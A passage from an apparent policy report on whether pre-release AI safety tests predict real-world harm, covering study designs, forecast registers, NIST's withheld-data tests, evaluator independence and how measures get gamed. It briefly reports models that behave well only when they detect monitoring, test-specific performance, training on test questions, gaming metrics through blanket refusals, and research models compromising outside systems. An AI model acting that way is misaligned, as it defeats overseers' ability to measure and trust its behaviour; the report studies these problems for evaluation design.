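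Doctors face the same problem when they use forecasts to decide whom to treat, because treatment changes who becomes ill. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simple case with two groups of patients whom doctors had previously treated alike. If a treatment helps both groups and doctors start giving it only to the high-risk group, the forecasts necessarily become worse at distinguishing patients who will fall ill from those who won't. The paper also shows that if a forecast is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, its use has not changed the outcomes, so it was not useful for making decisions. A fall in accuracy can therefore mean that people acted on a forecast and prevented harm.

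High accuracy can also hide a mistake. In another of their examples, a hospital stops giving radiotherapy to cancer patients it predicts will die soon. These patients have fast-growing tumours, which respond best to radiotherapy, so they die sooner without it and the forecast looks accurate. Something similar could happen with AI if a developer searched more thoroughly for harm from models that had done badly on a test. The developer would find more harm, and the test would seem to have predicted it even if those models were no worse than others.

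Making two forecasts would address the first problem, one for the model without the new safeguards and one for the product as released. The agency can check the forecast for the released product directly. To check the other, it needs to know how much harm the safeguards prevented. If an experiment shows that they prevented 80%, a rate of 1.6 harms per million with safeguards implies 1.6 ÷ 0.2 = 8 per million without them. To address the second problem, the agency should search for harm equally thoroughly whatever a model's test score.

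### When people use a model differently

A forecast may also fail because the model's users change. Suppose health conversations make up 1% of use and cause 50 harms per million conversations, while all other conversations cause one per million. The overall rate is about 1.5 per million. If health conversations grow to 3% of use, the overall rate rises to about 2.5 per million, even though the model gives the same answers.

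The solution is to forecast each type of conversation separately and weight the forecasts by the actual mix of conversations after release. The agency can then tell whether the developer misjudged the model or its users. But this doesn't work for types of conversation that a new ability makes possible.

### Choosing a study design

Each of these designs measures how harm changes with the model or its safeguards:

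| Design | What researchers compare | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staggered release | Places that get a model early and places that get it later | Fairly common harms in official records | The effect is small if few people use the model |
| Randomised safeguards | Users with and without an extra protection | The effect of a safeguard | Very rare harms need too many users |
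| Matched cases and controls | People who came to harm and similar people who didn't | Rare, severe harms | People who choose different models may differ in other ways |
| Comparison across versions | Harm before and after an update | Quick checks of every release | Use and reporting may change at the same time |

The British government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2025) points out that software makes it unusually easy to control who gets an AI system and when. The guidance covers the government's own AI projects, but access to commercial chatbots is just as easy to control. Its conditions for a good experiment include a clearly defined population and outcome, a system that stays stable enough to study, and enough people. It also recommends consulting an ethics committee.

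In a staggered release, the developer would give the new model to randomly chosen regions a few months before the others. Suppose the share of heart attack patients who reach hospital late rises from 30% to 31% in the early regions and from 30% to 30.6% in the rest. The new model's estimated effect is the difference between these increases, 0.4 percentage points. This estimate doesn't require matching patients to conversations. But if only 4% of heart attack patients consult the chatbot, a 0.4-point increase across all patients means a ten-point increase among those who do. A smaller effect could easily be mistaken for ordinary differences between regions.

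Randomising safeguards raises an ethical problem, because no developer should remove a protection that it believes people need. A developer could instead add one, such as a prominent button for calling an ambulance, shown to a randomly chosen half of the users who mention chest pain. Researchers can sometimes learn about existing safeguards without randomising anything. Suppose a filter blocks requests that score above a certain risk level. Requests just above and just below the cut-off should be nearly alike, so a difference in what happens next is probably due to the filter.

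For rare harms, researchers could start with the people harmed. Suppose they find 90 patients who asked a chatbot about their symptoms and reached hospital late, of whom 60 had asked model A and 30 model B. They also find 80 patients of similar age, sex and symptoms who asked a chatbot but arrived on time, 40 of whom had asked each model. The odds of having asked A are 2 to 1 in the late group and 1 to 1 in the second group, so people who asked A had twice the odds of arriving late as people who asked B. The second group shows how much people use each model, so the researchers don't need the developers' usage figures. They also avoid unequal reporting if the hospitals find every late patient in the same way. But they need permission to see the conversations, and matching can't remove differences that nobody recorded.

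Comparing versions of a model is the easiest design, since developers update their models anyway. The comparison is more convincing when researchers also look at a competing chatbot that didn't change that month. If harm rises for both, the update is probably not the cause.

None of these studies alone can show that a test predicts harm, because each gives only one measured difference in harm to compare with the difference the test predicted. For heart attacks and other serious harms, matched case-control studies seem the most practical place to start because they require the least cooperation from developers.

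### Catastrophes that have never happened

All these designs rely on counting harms that have occurred, so none can settle whether a test correctly predicts an unprecedented catastrophe. Four years without one would still be consistent, at the 95% level, with a yearly chance as high as 53%. Scoring forecasts doesn't help much either. If one expert puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.3% a year and another at 3%, a year without one favours the first expert's forecast by a factor of only 0.997 ÷ 0.97, or about 1.03. It would take about 109 such years to favour it by 20 to 1, and this assumes that the risk stays constant while the models change.

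Outcome data could also mislead if a model behaved well only when it detected signs of monitoring. Kaur points out that if a model adopts a single strategy once it detects a test, all its test results depend on that strategy, so more tests can reveal only a limited amount. The same limit would apply to monitored conversations with users.

Kaur argues that when a harm is too rare for any feasible benchmark to measure, developers should rely on other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks. Researchers could partly address the problem by counting something more common, such as answers that come close to being dangerous. But they would have to assume that fewer such answers mean a lower chance of catastrophe, and no outcome data exist to check that assumption.

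## How repeated checks could build a science of evaluation

One comparison between two models can't show that a test predicts harm, because even a useless test has an even chance of identifying the safer model. Evidence about which tests work would accumulate if developers used them to forecast the harm from every new model, somebody checked each forecast, and researchers pooled the results across models and companies. They could then revise or retire the tests that led to bad forecasts.

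### How the evidence adds up

Suppose a good test picks the safer of two successive models 80% of the time and a useless one picks it 50% of the time. Each correct forecast multiplies the odds that the test is good by 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6, and each wrong one multiplies them by 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4. If a developer makes four forecasts in a year and gets three right, the odds rise by a factor of 1.6³ × 0.4, or about 1.6. Someone who began with even odds would now be 62% confident that the test is good. Five developers using the same test would make 20 forecasts in a year, which would take a single developer five years. If 16 of the 20 are right, the odds rise by a factor of about 47, and the same person would be 98% confident.

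This calculation assumes that the forecasts are independent and that the test works equally well for every developer. If one company has trained its models on the test questions, forecasts for those models may fail while the others succeed, so researchers should also report each company's results separately.

At present, researchers usually replace a benchmark because it has saturated, meaning that the best models all get nearly full marks. Weidinger and colleagues contrast a mature science, which refines its instruments over time, with the rapid production of benchmarks that everyone expects to be obsolete within months. Saturation shows that a test can't distinguish between the latest models, but not whether its scores ever had anything to do with harm. A cumulative approach would consider both:

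| | Scores predicted harm | Scores did not predict harm |
|---|---|---|
| New models still differ in their scores | Keep the test | Revise or retire it |
| Nearly all new models get full marks | Keep it as a minimum standard and add a harder test | Retire it |

Evaluators who look only at saturation will keep a useless test as long as models score differently on it, and they may discard a saturated test that could still identify an unusually dangerous model.

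### What other fields learned

One lesson Weidinger and colleagues draw from transport, aerospace and medicine is that tests improve safety when they track risks in real use. They report that by December 2023, fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI took account of how people interact with the system, and fewer than 10% considered the wider context.

Researchers also have to keep refining both what they measure and how they measure it. Early road safety efforts targeted drivers' mistakes through licences and laws against drunk driving. When accidents kept rising, attention turned to how well the car protected people, and European rules later extended this idea to pedestrians and cyclists. Thermometers developed in a similar way. Early ones gave different readings from one another, which showed scientists that they needed a more reliable liquid, and scientists learned more about temperature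 by calibrating them.

For AI, Weidinger and colleagues propose comparing results from before and after deployment. In their example, a benchmark shows that a model's computer code works, but monitoring shows that users often misunderstand the code and apply it wrongly. Testers could then also measure how easy the code is to read, since harder coding problems would not have revealed the fault.

Their last lesson is that this work needs institutions and money. They credit central public testing with making possible the chemist Harvey Wiley's "Poison Squad" experiments, in which he studied the effects of chemicals on a group of volunteers over several years. AI testing is already expensive. In 2022, running Stanford's HELM benchmarks once on 30 models cost $38,000 in fees and took 20,000 hours on specialised processors, even though Anthropic and Microsoft let the researchers use their models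 for free. A cumulative programme would have to repeat such tests for every release and also pay for outcome data.

### Checking a single claim

Salaudeen and colleagues propose a framework for deciding what evidence people need before they rely on a test result. Stanford HAI's guide for policymakers, *Validating Claims About AI*, reduces it to three questions: what someone is claiming, what they tested, and what evidence shows that the test supports the claim.

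Someone might claim that a chatbot is safe for medical advice because it did well on exam questions. The first step under the framework is to ask whether the claim concerns a criterion, which can be measured directly, or a construct, which is abstract. Safety is a construct. A related criterion would be whether people who ask the chatbot about chest pain reach hospital as quickly as similar people who don't.

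The next step is to compare the claim with what the test measured. The exam measured correct answers, not hospital arrivals. Getting from one to the other takes two inferences, that a model with correct answers gives patients good advice and that patients follow it. The larger the gap, the more evidence the claim needs. The framework divides that evidence into five kinds of validity, applied here to chest pain:

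| Kind of validity | Question | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the test questions cover the ways people describe chest pain? | A comparison with real conversations |
| Criterion, including predictive | Do people who use models with better scores reach hospital sooner? | Forecasts checked against hospital records |
| Construct | Does the score measure the quality of advice or just skill at exams? | Doctors' ratings of advice in realistic conversations |
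| External | Does the result hold for other patients and settings? | Repeat studies in other groups |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on the score? | A check on whether hospitals cut their telephone advice lines because a chatbot scored well |

The British trial of medical chatbots has already answered part of this. The models usually named a relevant condition on their own, but people using them named one much less often. The high score therefore supports the narrow claim that a model can identify a condition from a doctor's full description, but not the claim about hospital arrivals.

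Salaudeen and colleagues stress that even if a test can't support a broad claim, it may still support a narrower one. A model that solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems can probably answer textbook questions on linear algebra, but its success is poor evidence that it reasons like a human expert. The distinction has legal consequences because the EU AI Act refers to benchmarks as one indicator of whether a model poses a systemic risk. If a benchmark doesn't track that risk, classifying models by it could give people a false sense of security.

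They also say that no single check settles whether a test is valid. Psychologists have been trying to improve the validity of intelligence tests for more than a century.

### What the government's testers don't know

*Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, published by CAISI and written by Keller, Steed and Bergman, lists unsolved problems in measuring AI. One is the subject of this report: "How well do pre-deployment evaluations predict post-deployment functionality, risk, and impacts?" Another is which test designs make results more informative about the real world.

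Several of their other questions would have to be answered before anyone could pool results. Researchers need to know how to combine the results of different evaluations and how to express the uncertainty in each. Some published benchmark results don't include error bars. They also need ways to measure how much a safeguard changes what happens to people, because an effective safeguard can make an accurate test look wrong.

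Keller and colleagues say that evaluators often neglect measurement after deployment. They ask for reproducible experiments that track outcomes over time, but they don't say who would collect the data.

### Benchmark developers without feedback

People who build safety benchmarks often don't find out whether their tests still work. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five of them, four in industry and one at a university, for about an hour each between November 2025 and January 2026. The benchmarks they built covered subjects such as mental health, bias and toxic language.

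Only one of the five regularly updated his benchmark. He gave each dataset an expected expiry date, because public questions soon end up in models' training data. The other four had not updated theirs since publication and had no plans to. One had meant to maintain his, but lost the incentive because he never learned whether anybody was using it after he put it online and presented it at a conference. Another said he would need new data to revise his mental health benchmark, and that such data were hard to get.

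Those in industry didn't test their own companies' products with published benchmarks, but relied on red-teaming, user logs and feedback, and changed their tests constantly. Companies rarely share these tests, so the people who publish benchmarks lack the deployment information that companies have. Li and colleagues conclude that without this feedback, benchmark developers have no reason to maintain their tests and lack the signals they need to judge whether the tests are still valid.

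Interviews with five people, recruited mostly through the researchers' own network, can't show how common this is, but they are better evidence of how a test can fall out of date without its maker noticing. Disagreement about what counts as harm can also make it difficult to check tests against it. The mental health researcher said that even psychiatrists struggled to agree, and he needed several rounds of training and discussion to get consistent labels.

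Li and colleagues suggest that a body such as NIST could collect information on how benchmarks perform and pass it to the benchmarks' developers. They also want academics and companies to agree on when to update or retire a test, for example when models saturate it or when its questions no longer resemble real use.

### A register, stable tests and old records

A public register of forecasts would stop developers from reporting only their successes. Suppose companies try 20 useless tests, and each has a 5% chance of appearing to predict harm by luck. There is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to work (1 − 0.95²⁰). If companies publish only that one, readers will think the test is good. With a register, readers would also see the other 19 results.

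Each entry would give the versions of the model and the test, the harm, the forecast, the scoring rule and the date of the check. The result would go in the same entry, whether or not it was favourable. If a forecast contained dangerous information, the developer could register only a checksum of the forecast document, then show the agency the document later and use the checksum to prove that nobody had changed it.

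CAISI (now CAISSI) would be an obvious host, but it has stopped publishing its research. An agency might not need new powers to begin. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that existing American laws on performance measurement, evidence-based policymaking and procurement already authorize continuing evaluation of AI. But those laws mostly govern what agencies themselves do and buy, so they would better support registering forecasts about AI that the government uses than forecasts about every public chatbot.

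Pooling results also requires tests that stay the same. Li and colleagues point out that software libraries have version numbers and warnings when a version should no longer be used, while benchmarks have no comparable system. A change to the grader matters as much as a change to the questions. If a new grader catches twice as many unsafe answers, a model can look twice as dangerous without having changed. When testers revise a test, they can run both versions on the same models for a while to learn how the scores compare.

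The software around the model can also affect its score. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that companies send models to an outside auditor at least a week before release. A company could ask the auditor to use the company's preferred software, but the auditor would also test the model with standard software and publish both results. According to the paper, however, it would be hard to verify that the tested model was nearly the same as the released one.

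Finally, outsiders need to be able to recheck old tests. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, a 2026 article in *Science*, Holz credits OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta with disclosing that their research models had compromised other organisations' systems, but says that nobody outside the companies could have discovered, reproduced or verified the incidents. For every test that informs a release, developers could keep the model's weights, the prompts, the settings and the complete outputs. An auditor could then search old outputs for a newly discovered fault. If the fault was there, the grader had missed it. Otherwise, the test had failed to provoke it, and the developer would need different questions.

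### NIST's tests on withheld data

NIST has begun to build a small part of this system. In July 2026 it launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), which tests models on data that their developers can't see. According to its road map (NIST, 2026), organisations can submit a dataset with a task, and developers can submit models. NIST runs the tests and publishes the scores with their uncertainty. Because the data stay secret, a model can't do well just by having seen the answers in training.

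NIST's programme provides a neutral host, common scoring and some protection against leaked questions. NIST hopes to expand it to hundreds of tests, but it began with three tests and results from one model. The three tests covered quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomic data and events in videos, and none measures harm to users.

The road map also contains no plan to forecast outcomes or collect data on them. NIST will identify each model by name, but if a developer updates a model without renaming it, the name may not be enough to match a score with a later incident. Participation is voluntary, so a developer can stay out if it expects a poor result. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs* warn that results on these tasks shouldn't be expected to carry over to new ones, though some generalisation may become possible with many more datasets.

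The infrastructure could still help check predictions of harm. A hospital, for example, could submit anonymised symptom descriptions from patients whose outcomes it knew. NIST would measure the quality of each model's advice on these cases, and researchers could later compare the scores with what happened to real users. That comparison would still need hospital records and usage figures, which AITE doesn't collect.

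### Why access is not enough

Companies have recently offered outsiders more access to their work. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. It is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

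The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states the problem with relying on such arrangements. An evaluator inside a company could read all its files, including test results and logs, and still not learn which users had heart attacks, because the company doesn't have that information.

An evaluator also needs a claim that the evidence could disprove. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators working inside companies should try to verify or falsify specific safety claims. Apollo is concerned with the risk that a model will secretly work against its developer, but the same approach would suit other harms. For example, collecting data on users could disprove the claim "Fewer than two users per million will delay treatment because of our advice", but not the claim "We take medical safety seriously". Apollo adds that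 these evaluations may achieve little if the evaluators lack resources or their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

Evaluations also need to be independent of the companies being assessed. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) observe that the companies that make and sell AI also help design and promote its evaluations, which serve both as marketing and as evidence about whether regulation is needed. NPR reports that outside evaluators work without uniform rules and have much less power than the companies they assess.

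More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They say that AI companies should not own or govern the organisations that evaluate them, do other significant business with those organisations, or make payment depend on the findings. They want each company to admit several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements. They also want evaluators to examine significant incidents of real-world harm, which would let the same people see both test results and outcomes.

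### When the checks become targets

A measure that predicts harm may stop doing so once companies have a reason to improve their scores on it. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, a 2026 essay by Gasser and colleagues in Issues in Science and Technology, applies this argument to AI. Its example of deliberate cheating is Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that recognised an emissions test and changed how the car ran during the test. Gasser and colleagues argue that AI models can learn to perform for a test without anyone telling them to.

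Gasser and colleagues probably overstate how quickly models adapt to tests. They describe models as adapting during testing, but a model's weights don't change in an ordinary test. Adaptation usually happens between tests, when a developer trains the model on similar tasks or chooses the version with the best score, so evaluators can change the questions before the next round.

Gasser and colleagues say that monitoring after release can also lose its value as companies learn how it works. If a regulator judged a developer by late hospital arrivals, the developer could make its chatbot refuse every question about chest pain. Recorded cases of bad advice would fall to zero, but the chatbot would also stop telling people with chest pain to call an ambulance. The developer could also count everyone who mentions their chest as a user at risk. If that tripled the number of users counted as at risk,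 the recorded rate of late arrivals would fall by two-thirds, even though just as many patients arrived late.

One reply is to use several measures that are hard to manipulate together. A chatbot that refused to discuss chest pain would be linked to fewer harms, but its refusals wouldn't reduce late arrivals among all heart attack patients in a region where many people use it. Gasser and colleagues recommend keeping such measures separate, because a combined score can hide a decline in one of them. They also want several evaluators with different incentives, so that a company can't satisfy them all in the same way.

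They would also give every major evaluation framework an expiry date, after which anyone who wanted to keep using it would have to show that it still worked. In the meantime, regulators would look for warning signs, such as sudden saturation or scores that improve while outcomes don't.

Gasser and colleagues think that regulators can learn from a test's failure. If a test stops predicting harm for one company but still works for the others, that company may have trained its models on the test. If it fails for all of them at once, people may have started using chatbots differently. A growing gap between scores on public and withheld questions suggests that models are learning the public ones. Researchers can make these comparisons only if they have kept the old forecasts and results.

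Pressure to improve a measure is also not always harmful. Carmakers' efforts to do well in the government's crash test seem to have done no harm, and a developer that actually gets more heart attack patients to hospital on time deserves its better figures. A developer can game an outcome measure only if the recorded harm can differ from the actual harm. An agency can reduce that difference by getting outcome data from hospitals instead of the developer, and by checking a random sample of conversations itself.

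However, if expiry dates mean that regulators replace a test every year, it may never cover enough models for anyone to tell whether it predicts harm. Regulators could reduce this problem by replacing the questions more often than the underlying task, and by keeping some withheld questions the same from year to year.
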